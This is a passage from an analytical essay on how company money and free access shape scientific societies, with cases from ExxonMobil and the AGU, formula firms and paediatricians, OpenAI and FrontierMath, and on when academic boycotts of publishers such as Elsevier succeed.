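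Bero called the 2017 results "definitive evidence" of bias (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). They are very good evidence that sponsored studies come out differently, but weaker evidence about why, because nobody randomly assigned funders to trials. A company that pays to test only its most promising drugs will get more favourable results even if it never interferes with the trials. The tobacco industry may likewise have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking did harm, rather than changing anyone's opinion. If so, a ban on tobacco money would not have changed those scientists' minds, though it would have made them less prominent.

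The pattern varies. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not.

Professional bodies mostly issue statements and guidelines rather than run trials, and the evidence on industry influence is thinner for these than for trials. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to favour a product when conflicts of interest were present. The confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69 includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect. Industry influence on basic science has been studied even less, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges. Anyone who wants to show that sponsoring an event changes a learned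 society's opinions therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

### ExxonMobil and the geophysicists' breakfast

In 2015 ExxonMobil paid $35,000 to sponsor the student breakfast at the autumn meeting of the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the main American society for earth and space scientists. AGU's policy barred money from organisations that spread misinformation about science. On 22 February 2016 a group of geoscientists published a letter asking AGU to drop the company as a sponsor. Inside Climate News' *AGU Will Accept Exxon Money, Despite Scientists’ Protest* reported 104 initial signatories. Action Network's *Stand with Scientists* put the later total at about 300, nearly 200 of them AGU members.

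The AGU's board met in April, read some 400 pages and voted by a majority to continue the society's relationship with ExxonMobil, including accepting its funding. The society's president, Margaret Leinen, explained on the AGU website that the board could not "determine unequivocally" whether the company was currently spreading misinformation. The board also saw no threat to the society's reputation. Board members unanimously thought that the dispute gave the AGU an obligation to bring scientists and the company together.

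The board asked for unequivocal proof, which gave ExxonMobil the benefit of every doubt. A court should do that before it punishes someone. But a company has no right to sponsor a breakfast, and turning down its money is hardly a punishment. The board could just as easily have asked whether it was confident that ExxonMobil met the policy.

Three board members declared potential conflicts of interest, and one of them did not vote. According to the statement, nearly every university represented in the room received some money from ExxonMobil. It would therefore have been hard to assemble a board with no connection to the company, though this doesn't show that the money influenced anyone.

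Over the summer, two members of Congress, Sheldon Whitehouse and Ted Lieu, wrote to the AGU asking it to reconsider. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American campaign group, wrote that ExxonMobil's leaders still disparaged climate science while claiming to accept it. In September the board confirmed its decision. Leinen and Davidson (2016), in *AGU Board Maintains Decision Regarding ExxonMobil*, defended it by citing the society's ability to "convene scientists of diverse views". Beneath their post, members asked for a vote of the whole membership, and several said they were leaving.

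Then ExxonMobil told the AGU that it did not intend to sponsor the 2016 breakfast. The AGU had spent most of a year defending its right to the money, and had lost much of its members' goodwill by doing so. It would have held the breakfast without the sponsorship. One person, a member since 1964, had offered to pay an extra $1.25 to register, which would have replaced the whole sum if 28,000 people had done the same.

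Engagement had no visible effect on the company either. In 2018 ExxonMobil left the American Legislative Exchange Council, a lobbying group whose work critics had cited as evidence of misinformation, but it left after a dispute within the council over climate policy. A discussion with geophysicists might have helped in ways outsiders cannot see, but nothing suggests that the discussion depended on the company paying for breakfast.

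### Formula milk and the paediatricians

Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health faced a similar choice over money from formula milk companies. Paediatricians want mothers to breastfeed where they can, and aggressive marketing of formula is associated with lower rates of breastfeeding. In 2016 the college's annual meeting voted by 66 to 53 to refuse the companies' money. The vote did not bind the college's council, which then surveyed the members. More than 20 times as many people took part in the survey as in the vote, and they favoured accepting the money with safeguards.

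In *The RCPCH and funding from infant formula companies* (Modi, 2016), the college's president argued for accepting the companies' money. Some babies need formula, including those whose mothers are having chemotherapy, and premature or sick babies may need special kinds that are expensive to develop. Paediatricians therefore have to work with the manufacturers. Modi also thought that some of the industry's profits should go towards children's health. The college would stop companies branding its annual conference, publish a list of donors, and put donations into a general fund so that no donor could attach its name to a project.

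These were serious safeguards. A general fund makes it hard for a company to choose topics, and the list lets members see who is paying. But neither removes the wish to keep a donor happy or changes the example the college sets. In *Why the RCPCH should stop taking funds from the Baby Food Industry* (2016), the paediatricians Waterston and Mason imagined the relief of colleagues around the world, especially in poor countries where companies paid for conference travel and gave hospitals free formula, who would see no reason to stop taking the money if the RCPCH took it.

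The question arose again in January 2019, when the college held a conference in Egypt sponsored by formula companies. Quartz's *Why the UK’s largest body of pediatricians will no longer take money* reported that critics wrote an open letter condemning such sponsorship, particularly in poorer countries. Ten days later the college suspended its agreements, and on 13 February its council decided to take no more money from the industry. Members overwhelmingly endorsed the decision at their next annual meeting, according to HIFA's *RCPCH members vote to end infant formula sponsorship*.

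Giving up money from formula milk firms cost the royal college very little. The BMJ's *Royal college stops taking funding from formula milk firms* (2019) put the lost income at about £40,000 a year, or roughly £2 for each of the college's 19,000 members. Within months, The BMJ and its sister journals said they would stop advertising formula, and mentioned the college's decision in the announcement.

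The companies kept marketing formula. In 2022 the World Health Organization and UNICEF published a survey of parents and pregnant women in eight countries, in which 84 per cent of the women in Britain had seen or heard formula marketing. The college had never had much leverage over their marketing. Nestlé and Danone, the companies it named when it suspended funding, would not miss £40,000 and could spend it on something else. But the college could now criticise them without anybody pointing out that it took their money.

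The college kept working with the companies on specialist milks. Charlotte Wright, who had led the 2016 protest, thought this reasonable. "But we shouldn't take money from companies we are trying to influence," she told The BMJ. The AGU had reasoned nearly the opposite, treating sponsorship as part of a relationship that gave scientists influence.

Working unpaid with formula companies also carries a risk. Chris van Tulleken of University College London warned that cow's milk allergy might be a "Trojan horse" for the industry, because more diagnoses mean more sales of special formula. A paediatrician who helps develop these products without a fee could still come to overdiagnose the allergy.

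### A zero-dollar goal for medical associations

American medical societies relied on money from drug and device companies. In April 2009, after about two years of debate, David Rothman of Columbia University and ten co-authors, several of them current or former officers of such societies, proposed in JAMA that the societies should aim to take nothing from these companies. They said a society should first cut industry support to no more than a quarter of its operating budget, and should never accept industry money for writing guidelines. PsychiatryOnline's *Proposals to Reduce Industry Dependence* (2009) noted exceptions for journal advertisements and fees for exhibition hall stands.

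Nobody voted on the proposal, and no society had to follow it. Even one of the paper's co-authors, James Scully, who ran the American Psychiatric Association, told American Medical News (2009) that he rejected the zero-dollar goal for all industry support. He thought societies could openly keep the money separate from their decisions. In *Conflict Free*, an article in a magazine for respiratory therapists, Benjamin argued that conferences, training and guidelines would probably be impossible without industry money.

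Benjamin had a point about the cost, which was far greater here than at the RCPCH. A society that gets a quarter of its budget from companies cannot replace that money with £2 from each member. But the money is also more dangerous to a society that would struggle to give it up, because that society has more reason to worry about whether sponsors will renew. Its claim that it could not survive without them is therefore a reason to worry about its judgement. The proposal's exceptions were also a weakness, because a society could report that it took no industry money and still earn millions from companies' stands and advertisements.

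Medical societies have partly restricted their ties to industry. In 2009 the American Psychiatric Association decided to phase out company-funded symposia at its annual meeting. In 2010 the Council of Medical Specialty Societies adopted a code that barred top officers from having direct financial ties to companies, but let societies keep taking company money. Such rules work only if somebody enforces them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) looked at 41 organisations that said most members of their guideline committees had to be free of conflicts of interest. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline in which most of the committee disclosed ties to companies.

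The proposal's purpose was to protect the judgement of the people who advise doctors. It placed no demands on the companies, so one would not expect it to have changed their behaviour.

### Company money in AI research

Mathematicians had their own funding quarrel well before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians had written them for a fee. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

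Most people learned of this only in January 2025, when an anonymous user raised it on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions had not known OpenAI would have this access. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

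When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed its set of problems, so the difference does not show that anyone cheated. But because of the secrecy, contributors wrote test questions for OpenAI without knowing it, and those who would have refused had no chance to do so. The benchmark has also remained useful to OpenAI, which in July 2026 advertised its latest model's score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).

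The Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), which covers AI ethics, dealt with its sponsor more abruptly. In December 2020 Google, which had helped to pay for the conference, forced out Timnit Gebru, a founder of FAccT and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. In February 2021 it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. Within days the conference organisers suspended Google's sponsorship and said they would review their policy on sponsors. The conference went ahead online, and Google reinstated neither researcher. The organisers had avoided an embarrassing association, but they had no more leverage over Google than the paediatricians had over Nestlé.

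Company money is common in AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Max Gnewuch and colleagues reported in 2025 that papers with such funding were cited more than others and tended to cite one another. Companies may be steering the field, or they may be picking the best laboratories and giving them more computers. Neither study measured whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the company, which the Cochrane review measured in medicine.

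### Whether free access creates the same dependence

OpenAI now gives scientists a non-cash benefit, free access to its models. In July 2026 it announced that 100,000 academic researchers would get this access. The first accounts lasted a year, and each was worth roughly a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). In November the company doubled the target to 200,000, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. By then 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reported.

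An account is safer than a grant in one way. Nobody can use it to pay a salary or run a conference, so losing it would not put anyone out of work. The November round also gives accounts to eligible applicants in the order they apply, which leaves OpenAI little room to reward its friends. A researcher who loses access can pay for it or switch to a rival's model. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants type.

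However, free products can change people's habits, and medicine has unusually good evidence of this from an experiment. In a study published in 2005, Richard Adair and Leah Holmgren randomly chose which of 29 trainee doctors at a Minneapolis clinic could use its free drug samples. Trainees with access to samples chose an over-the-counter drug in 24 per cent of their decisions, compared with 39 per cent for the others. The study was small, but because access was random, a prior liking for the products cannot explain the difference.

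Free access to ChatGPT could influence scientists' work more than free drug samples influence doctors' prescriptions. In OpenAI's own survey of over 1,800 scientists, *Science at the Frontier*, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This could shift which topics they study, even if nobody at OpenAI intends it. Laboratories that build their routines around one company's software will also find it expensive to switch. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's push into research labs explained* describes the programme as part of a strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in research.

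OpenAI can change the terms of its free access. It gave the first group of participants ChatGPT Pro, but new participants get the cheaper Plus subscription because OpenAI found that most people's use would have fitted within the lower limits. This is a sensible way to reach more people, and it harmed nobody who had already joined. But a department that plans its work around free access is relying on a decision that OpenAI will make again next year.

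Participants in the survey estimated that the same work would have taken them nearly twice as long without AI, and OpenAI published the finding alongside the expansion of the programme. The survey had no comparison group, and OpenAI had given the respondents a valuable product. Their estimates may be right, but this is a company's favourable study of its own product, and the Cochrane review found that such studies are favourable more often than others.

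OpenAI has accidentally made a better study possible. In August more than 13,000 people applied for a first group of 10,000 accounts. Each application could cover up to five accounts, and OpenAI chose among the eligible applicants by lottery. Winners and losers should therefore have been alike on average before the draw. Researchers could follow both groups for two years and compare which subjects they worked on, how often they criticised OpenAI in public, and whether they supported stricter regulation of AI. If the winners became noticeably gentler towards the company than the losers, free access would be having the effect that critics attribute to sponsorship. The researchers would need OpenAI's list of applicants, or would have to find enough applicants themselves. The November round cannot be used this way because OpenAI dropped the lottery.

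Some of AGMAI's members work close to this programme. The Institute for Advanced Study, which hosts the group, was one of the first places where OpenAI offered free access. It is also one of five institutes that get both money and models from Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics*. Neither arrangement is a payment to the advisers, and OpenAI made its offer before the group existed. The members could remove any doubt by saying which of them have free accounts, as Gowers did before he joined.

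### Taking money and giving advice

The AGU's board considered keeping its contacts with ExxonMobil while refusing the company's sponsorship, but then passed a single motion approving both "current engagement" and the funding. One angry member pointed out that the decision "was whether to continue accepting Exxon money". The board's best argument, that scientists should talk to the energy industry, supported the contacts but not the funding. The paediatricians separated contact from funding in 2019, and their work on specialist milks continued.

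People who oppose unpaid advice can read too much into the studies of drug trials and passive smoking, which are about scientists with financial ties to the companies whose products they assess. The studies don't measure how likely an unpaid adviser is to become less independent. She has no grant to lose, but she may grow fond of the people she deals with, want them to consult her again, or accept their view of which questions matter. AGMAI showed no sign of this when it opened its advice with an objection OpenAI had not invited, though its independence could still weaken after years of friendly meetings.

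Companies can also give money without controlling how it is spent. OpenAI has given $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI. If the foundation alone decides who receives the money, mathematicians with grants have no reason to please OpenAI, though the foundation may still want to please it in the hope of another donation. AGMAI had recommended this kind of arrangement.

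AHM's pledge restricts what members give to a company, paid or unpaid, but does not mention what they accept from one. A member who has not joined the AI-free caucus could take a free ChatGPT account from OpenAI without breaking the pledge, as long as she sent the company no feedback. But she could not join AGMAI, even though it would not pay her.

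## When withholding work has changed publishers and institutions

Mathematicians tried withholding their work from a company long before they argued about OpenAI. Timothy Gowers, now a member of AGMAI, had for years quietly avoided journals owned by Elsevier, the world's largest scientific publisher. In January 2012 he announced on his blog that he would have nothing more to do with them. Thousands of researchers joined him, and universities in several countries later cancelled their subscriptions. Some of these boycotts achieved a lot and others almost nothing.

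### What gives a company a reason to comply

A simple model helps explain the difference, though it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its quantities for a real company. Let V be the yearly value to the company of a community's cooperation, and let s be the share of that cooperation that people withdraw. The company can replace a fraction r of what it loses, perhaps by finding other referees, so the boycott leaves it worse off by sV(1 − r) a year. Let c be the yearly cost of meeting the demand.

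In a conditional boycott, people promise to return if the company meets their demand. A company that complies pays c and gets their cooperation back. One that holds out saves c but goes on losing sV(1 − r). It therefore has a reason to comply when

sV(1 − r) > c

If scientists refuse to work with a company whatever it does, the company loses sV(1 − r) whether or not it complies. Complying would also require it to pay c, so the boycott gives it no incentive to behave better, even if the loss is large.

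A hypothetical publisher receives articles, refereeing and editing worth £10 million a year from one field. If a fifth of the field withdraws and the publisher can replace half of what it loses, the boycott costs it £10 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = £1 million a year. If meeting the demand would cost £600,000 a year, the publisher would save £400,000 a year by giving way. The table shows its loss for other values of s and r.

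| Share withdrawn (s) | Publisher replaces 20% (r = 0.2) | Publisher replaces 50% (r = 0.5) | Publisher replaces 80% (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.8 million | £0.5 million | £0.2 million |
| 20% | £1.6 million | £1.0 million | £0.4 million |
| 40% | £3.2 million | £2.0 million | £0.8 million |

The publisher has a reason to comply if withheld work would lose it more than £0.6 million. Losing a tenth of the field who are hard to replace does as much damage as losing two-fifths who are easy to replace. Organisers' strength therefore depends on how hard the signatories are to replace as well as how many there are.

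The model leaves several things out. The company has to believe both that people will stay away if it ignores their demands and that they will come back if it complies. The cost of complying also includes whatever other customers will ask for once they hear about it, so a concession that looks cheap for one customer may be very expensive for two thousand. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (Arnold and Cohn, 2012) quotes an Elsevier vice-president who was trying to keep one university's prices secret in 2009 because other customers who knew them "could demand the same pricing".

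People may also refuse permanently because they want to keep out of something they think is wrong, or to free their time for building an alternative. They can deter a company by threatening to leave for good, although the threat loses its force once they carry it out.

### The Cost of Knowledge boycott

The campaigners against Elsevier objected to its high prices and to bundling, which meant selling libraries large packages of journals that included many they didn't want. They also objected to its support for the Research Works Act, a bill that would have stopped American government agencies from requiring public access to research they had funded. Tyler Neylon, a mathematician who worked in the technology industry, built a website called The Cost of Knowledge where researchers could pledge not to publish in Elsevier's journals, referee for them or edit them. Each person chose which of the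 three to give up.

More than 2,000 people signed the boycott in the first week, over 8,000 had signed by early March, and the total eventually passed 18,000. Only about a fifth of the early signatories were mathematicians, according to *The Cost of Knowledge* (Baez, 2012), a statement by 34 mathematicians explaining the boycott.

On 27 February 2012, about five weeks after Gowers's post, Elsevier stopped supporting the bill. Its sponsors in Congress abandoned it within hours, according to STM (2012), the publishers' trade association. *Elsevier Withdraws Support For the Research Works Act* (Price, 2012) reproduced the company's announcement, which mentioned concerns from "some Elsevier journal authors, editors and reviewers". On the same day the company wrote to mathematicians, promising lower prices and opening the archives of 14 mathematics journals, except for the latest four years.

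Elsevier denied that the boycott had made it stop supporting the bill. In *Five Minutes with Tim Gowers and Tyler Neylon* (2012), an interview that a London School of Economics blog republished from the open-access group SPARC, Gowers guessed that there was "at least some connection", because the bill was damaging the company's image. The timing and the announcement's wording support his guess. But libraries and universities were also campaigning against the bill, so the boycott probably wasn't the only cause.

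Elsevier lost little by these concessions. It stopped supporting a bill that Congress had not passed, and it told readers in the same announcement that it still opposed government mandates. It conceded much less on prices. The list prices of its mathematics journals fell by just over 5 per cent in total for 2013, by The Aperiodical's calculation, and few customers paid list prices anyway. The number theorist Greg Martin resigned from an Elsevier editorial board that year, having concluded that "essentially nothing has changed", according to The Aperiodical's *Elsevier one year on*. Elsevier's profit margin rose from 36 per cent in 2010 to 39 per cent in 2013, according to SPARC's *Beyond the Boycott* (2014).

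The boycott also gave Elsevier little idea of how to end it. The website invited people to withhold support unless the company radically changed how it operated, which was a vague condition. The 34 mathematicians acknowledged that participants had different goals. Some wanted to abolish journals altogether, and others would have settled for non-profit publishers. In a joint statement in January 2013, circulated by Bishop (2013) as *Cost of Knowledge update, Elsevier boycott one year on*, 24 organisers and supporters welcomed Elsevier's concessions but said they would continue the boycott. That was reasonable, since their main complaints remained. But Elsevier had made several changes without getting any labour back, so it had little reason to make more.

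Gowers didn't regard this as a failure. He said in the same 2012 interview that the boycott "wasn't aimed at getting concessions out of Elsevier" and was meant to push mathematicians into building a better system for themselves. By that standard it did fairly well. Within a year mathematicians had a new open-access journal, *Forum of Mathematics*, and plans for journals that would run on top of free online archives. A refusal with no clear end can work for this purpose because its success doesn't depend on the company.

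### How many people kept their word

A pledge puts pressure on a company only if people keep it. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked what about 500 chemists and about 500 psychologists had published in the four years or so after they pledged not to publish with Elsevier. Of the whole sample, 23 per cent had published in an Elsevier journal, 37 per cent had published only elsewhere, and 19 per cent had published nothing. The researchers could not identify the other 21 per cent. So among those known to have published, 38 per cent had broken the pledge, chemists more often than psychologists.

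This sounds worse than it is. The researchers pointed out that many of the lapsed signatories were neither first nor last author, so they may have had little say over where the paper went. Others may not have realised that Elsevier owned the journal. Without the pledge, the share publishing with Elsevier might also have been higher. Elsevier published about a quarter of German researchers' articles in 2015, and someone who wrote five papers and chose journals in that proportion would have about a three in four chance of placing at least one with Elsevier. Compared with that, 38 per cent suggests that many signatories were making an effort, although some, like Gowers, had probably avoided Elsevier already.

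Even so, the boycott was small. Heyman and colleagues estimated that if the pattern held in other fields, about 5,000 people were clearly keeping their promise not to publish with Elsevier, "a drop in the ocean" of the world's scientists. They compared the problem to a social dilemma. Each researcher does best if everyone else boycotts Elsevier while she keeps publishing in its good journals, because she gets both the publication on her CV and the lower prices. But if enough researchers reason this way, prices won't fall.

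Gowers had tried to deal with this by making the boycott public, because he thought people would find it easier to join if they could see that many others had. He also saw joining as a matter of what researchers owed each other. American Libraries quoted his view that the moral issues lay "between mathematicians and other mathematicians", since anyone who publishes with Elsevier makes it easier for the company to harm universities. Organisers could go further and write a pledge that takes effect only when a set number have signed. Nobody would then have to make a sacrifice alone, but the company would lose nothing until enough people had signed.

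Free-riding is easiest to excuse in people who would risk the most by joining a boycott. Neylon said that the signatories were mainly older researchers with tenure and young people who were not seeking it. Postdocs, whose next job depends on where they publish, were the hardest to recruit. Qiaochu Yuan, a young mathematician, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum* that he was spreading news of the boycott but not signing, because an Elsevier journal might be the best place for one of his papers in a few years. Henry Cohn replied that this was reasonable. He thought that mathematicians had enough other journals to keep the risk small, but he would not advise anyone to seriously damage their career.

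The 34 mathematicians wrote that senior signatories should do their best to protect junior colleagues who gave up publishing with Elsevier. The 34 had no way to enforce this, and a hiring committee in another country might never have heard of the boycott. Letting people choose what to withhold protected junior researchers better, because a postdoc could stop refereeing for Elsevier, and lose very little, without having to turn down a leading journal and perhaps lose a job.

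### The University of California's cancellation

A university can withhold subscription money as well as labour. The University of California (UC) has ten campuses and produces nearly a tenth of all American research. It was paying Elsevier about $11 million a year in subscriptions under a five-year contract due to end on 31 December 2018. When negotiations began that July, UC publicly demanded that Elsevier charge less overall and make articles by UC authors free to read by default, under the same contract that gave the university access to Elsevier's journals.

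According to slides by Willmott and MacKie-Mason (2019), who worked on the University of California's side, Elsevier refused for six months to discuss a combined contract, then offered one in January 2019, just after the old contract lapsed. MacKie-Mason, Berkeley's university librarian, said in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The University of California and Elsevier* (2019) that the remaining difference was mainly about price. The university broke off negotiations at the end of February. Elsevier said in its *Letter to Elsevier Editors in UC System* that its offer already provided a path to much more open access, and that researchers still preferred to publish for free.

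Elsevier kept the journals open to UC until 10 July 2019, then cut off access to new articles. The two sides reached a four-year agreement in March 2021, and access returned on 1 April, nearly 21 months after the cut-off. The agreement let UC's authors make their articles free to read by default in most Elsevier journals, with *The Lancet* and the Cell Press titles to follow. The university said in *UC and Elsevier* (2021) that the agreement met both its goals.

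The University of California (UC) had won more on access than on price. Hiltzik (2021), in *UC achieves another big win in its long battle*, put the value of the agreement at about $13 million a year, slightly more than the $12 million UC had proposed in 2019. The agreement restored Elsevier's 2018 income from UC without the usual annual increases, which UC counted as a saving of about 7 per cent, according to Library Journal's *University of California, Elsevier Reach Transformative OA Agreement*.

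Losing $11 million a year can't by itself have made Elsevier give way, because UC's subscriptions were about 0.3 per cent of the company's 2020 revenue of $3.74 billion. The danger to Elsevier was that other universities would follow. By May 2019, 41 other institutions in North America had publicly backed UC. Elsevier also had less to lose by giving way than before. It had reached an open-access agreement with Sweden's universities in late 2019, so conceding one to California set less of a precedent. Hiltzik also mentioned European funders' rules on free access, deals by rival publishers, and the pandemic, during which publishers had temporarily made research on the coronavirus free.

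Withholding labour played a much smaller part. MacKie-Mason said that the libraries took no position on whether academics should stop editing, refereeing or submitting papers. In a poll of about 7,300 people at the university, only 15 per cent said that losing access would affect their decision to publish with Elsevier. UC's authors had been contributing about 4,700 papers a year to Elsevier, which published more than 560,000 in 2020. If 15 per cent of UC's papers had gone elsewhere, the company would have lost about 700 a year, which it could easily replace.

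Some of the university's academics withheld work that was harder to replace. In August 2019, 31 professors suspended their service on the editorial boards of Cell Press journals, as Grens reported in *UC Faculty Protest Elsevier by Suspending Work for Cell Press*. They hoped to resume it once Elsevier and the university signed a contract, according to Research Professional News. This was a conditional boycott of the sort in the model, and Elsevier knew the condition for ending it.

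UC's later dealings with Elsevier show that one success does not resolve a dispute permanently. The contract for 2026 and 2027 again lowered the libraries' base cost. But the university told ESAC, which keeps a register of such agreements, that it had not obtained controls on increases in Elsevier's per-article fees, or some changes to help more authors choose open access.

### Germany's five years without Elsevier

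In 2014 Germany's main research organisations set up Projekt DEAL to negotiate with the large publishers for the whole country. They wanted permanent access to all of each publisher's journals, automatic open access for articles by German authors, and a fair price based on how many articles those authors published. *No Deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. About 70 institutions let their Elsevier contracts lapse at the end of 2016. Elsevier cut off their access, then restored it six weeks later without a new contract. Another 110 or so institutions let theirs lapse a year later. Talks collapsed in July 2018, and Elsevier cut off all these institutions from new issues. By the end of that year, more than 200 had no contract.

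German institutions held out until September 2023. Under the new agreement, Elsevier charges €2,550 per article in most of its journals, less than the €2,750 that DEAL had agreed with its rivals Wiley and Springer Nature. The estimated cost in ESAC's register is about 40 per cent below what German institutions used to pay Elsevier in subscriptions. Elsevier would earn about €35 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Germany finally seals ‘milestone’ publishing deal with Elsevier* (2023). If both figures are right, the institutions had once been paying about €58 million. Germany won a much larger price cut than California, but waited more than twice as long.

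Elsevier may have held out for so long because it feared other countries would ask for the same terms. It could survive without Germany's money for years, but it had good reason not to offer those terms everywhere. By 2023 such agreements were common. Gerard Meijer, DEAL's deputy spokesman, cited this change among publishers and a change of negotiators as reasons for the deal. Elsevier also had a new chief executive.

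German researchers, meanwhile, kept publishing with Elsevier. Fraser and colleagues examined about 410,000 articles whose first and last authors both worked at the affected institutions. Elsevier's share of these articles fell from 25.3 per cent in 2015 to 20.6 per cent in 2020. The largest yearly falls, 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, came in the two years after the cut-off, and the team concluded that it had made some researchers less willing to publish with Elsevier. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the decline had begun two years before the cut-off, and in 12 of the 22 disciplines Elsevier's losses were no greater in the two years after it than in the two years before.

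The same study helps explain how Germany could hold out. The share of citations going to Elsevier's articles fell by only 0.4 percentage points in 2019 and 0.6 in 2020, so researchers were evidently still reading them. They could ask authors for copies, borrow through other libraries or use pirate sites. In the model's terms, Elsevier was withholding its articles from the Germans, who could replace most of what they lost.

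The loss of access still caused trouble. In a survey of 384 researchers at Münster's medical faculty, 66 per cent said they now needed more time to find papers, and 46 per cent thought they were at a competitive disadvantage. But libraries got used to it. When DEAL reached an agreement, its lead negotiator, Günter Ziegler, warned that after five years institutions might no longer have the budget to join. A company that waits for a boycott to collapse may therefore lose sales because its customers have spent the money elsewhere.

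### Nature Machine Intelligence and KAIST

AI researchers organised two boycotts in the spring of 2018. One failed despite having thousands of supporters, while the other got what it asked for within a week with a few dozen.

The larger boycott concerned *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University published a statement whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. More than 3,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They said machine learning did not need journals that charged readers or authors. Springer Nature replied that spreading the costs among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. The journal launched on time and became one of the most cited in its field.

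It is very hard for a boycott to leave a selective journal short of papers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* needed perhaps a hundred good papers a year, and it could get them from people who had not signed, including biologists and engineers who used machine learning and welcomed a journal with *Nature* in its name. Even if 90 per cent of the field had stayed away, the other 10 per cent could have supplied enough papers. Meeting the signatories' demand would also have been expensive, because the publisher would have had to run the journal without charging for it or not launch it at all.

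Machine-learning researchers had done better in 2001, when about 40 editors resigned from the journal *Machine Learning* over its restrictions on access. They put their effort into the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which soon became one of the field's leading journals. Most researchers then no longer needed the old journal, though the resignations hadn't reformed it.

The smaller boycott targeted KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wrote to KAIST to ask what the centre would do, but did not get the assurances he wanted. On 4 April he and more than 50 other researchers, from about 30 countries, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects. The boycott would last until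 KAIST's president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and repeated the signatories' phrase. The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April.

KAIST knew exactly what it had to say to meet this demand, and it could do so in a day. The boycotters were also hard to replace, since a university that wants an international reputation needs eminent foreigners to visit and work with it. The result is less impressive as a change in conduct, because the centre stayed open and the promise gave outsiders no right to inspect its work. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST had never planned to build the weapons, and the boycott got it to say so publicly. That has some value, because anyone who later discovers such a project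 can hold the university to its president's words.

### Why cancelled contracts press harder than pledges

Money is much harder for a publisher to replace than labour. If a referee refuses, the editor asks somebody else. Publishers have even replaced whole editorial boards. The editors of Elsevier's linguistics journal *Lingua* all resigned in 2015 and founded a rival, *Glossa*, but Elsevier owned the name *Lingua*, appointed a new board and kept publishing. If the University of California stops paying its subscription, however, no other customer will make up the lost revenue, because Elsevier could already sell the same journals to everybody else.

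Cancelling also removes the free-rider problem inside the institution. A chemist at Berkeley who thought the dispute was foolish could still submit papers to Elsevier, but she could not renew the university's subscription on her own. The university also had negotiators who could present its demands to Elsevier and accept an offer. Nobody could do that for The Cost of Knowledge, which had no leader beyond what Arnold and Cohn called Gowers's "symbolic position as the first boycotter".

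Universities can organise withdrawals of labour more effectively too. In 2015 the Dutch universities asked their academics to resign as editors of Elsevier journals. If that failed, they planned to escalate and could eventually have asked scientists to stop publishing in the journals, according to another London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2015). Within months they had an agreement in principle on open access, although one critic called it meagre. Sometimes pausing negotiations is enough. Australian and New Zealand universities suspended talks with Elsevier one November, resumed them in December, and secured an improved agreement starting in 2026, Knowledgespeak reported. Elsevier had already seen other countries walk away, so it had reason to take the threat seriously.

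An institution needs its researchers' support before it can do any of this, because they are the ones who lose access. UC had spent much of 2018 preparing them by holding town-hall meetings on every campus, putting academics on the negotiating team and planning other ways to get articles. Its guide for other universities, *Negotiating with scholarly journal publishers* (2019), advised them to find out in advance whether their staff would accept doing without subscriptions. A third of the people in UC's poll reported a significant impact from losing access, but in the health sciences 52 per cent did.

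Individual pledges can help create this support. The Cost of Knowledge organisers wrote in 2013 that prices would not fall until more libraries cancelled, and that libraries could cancel only if researchers would put up with it. Thousands of signatures were evidence that many would. Nobody can measure how much the boycott influenced California or Germany, but it helped librarians argue that academics cared about the issue.

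But institutions may settle for less than the boycotters wanted. Many of the mathematicians who joined the 2012 boycott disliked large bundles, and some strongly opposed charging authors to publish. California and Germany accepted contracts that cover nearly all of Elsevier's journals and charge for each article. Elsevier's operating profit in 2020 was $1.4 billion, about 37 per cent of its revenue, which is roughly the margin that had angered mathematicians a decade earlier.

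### Boycotters who kept talking

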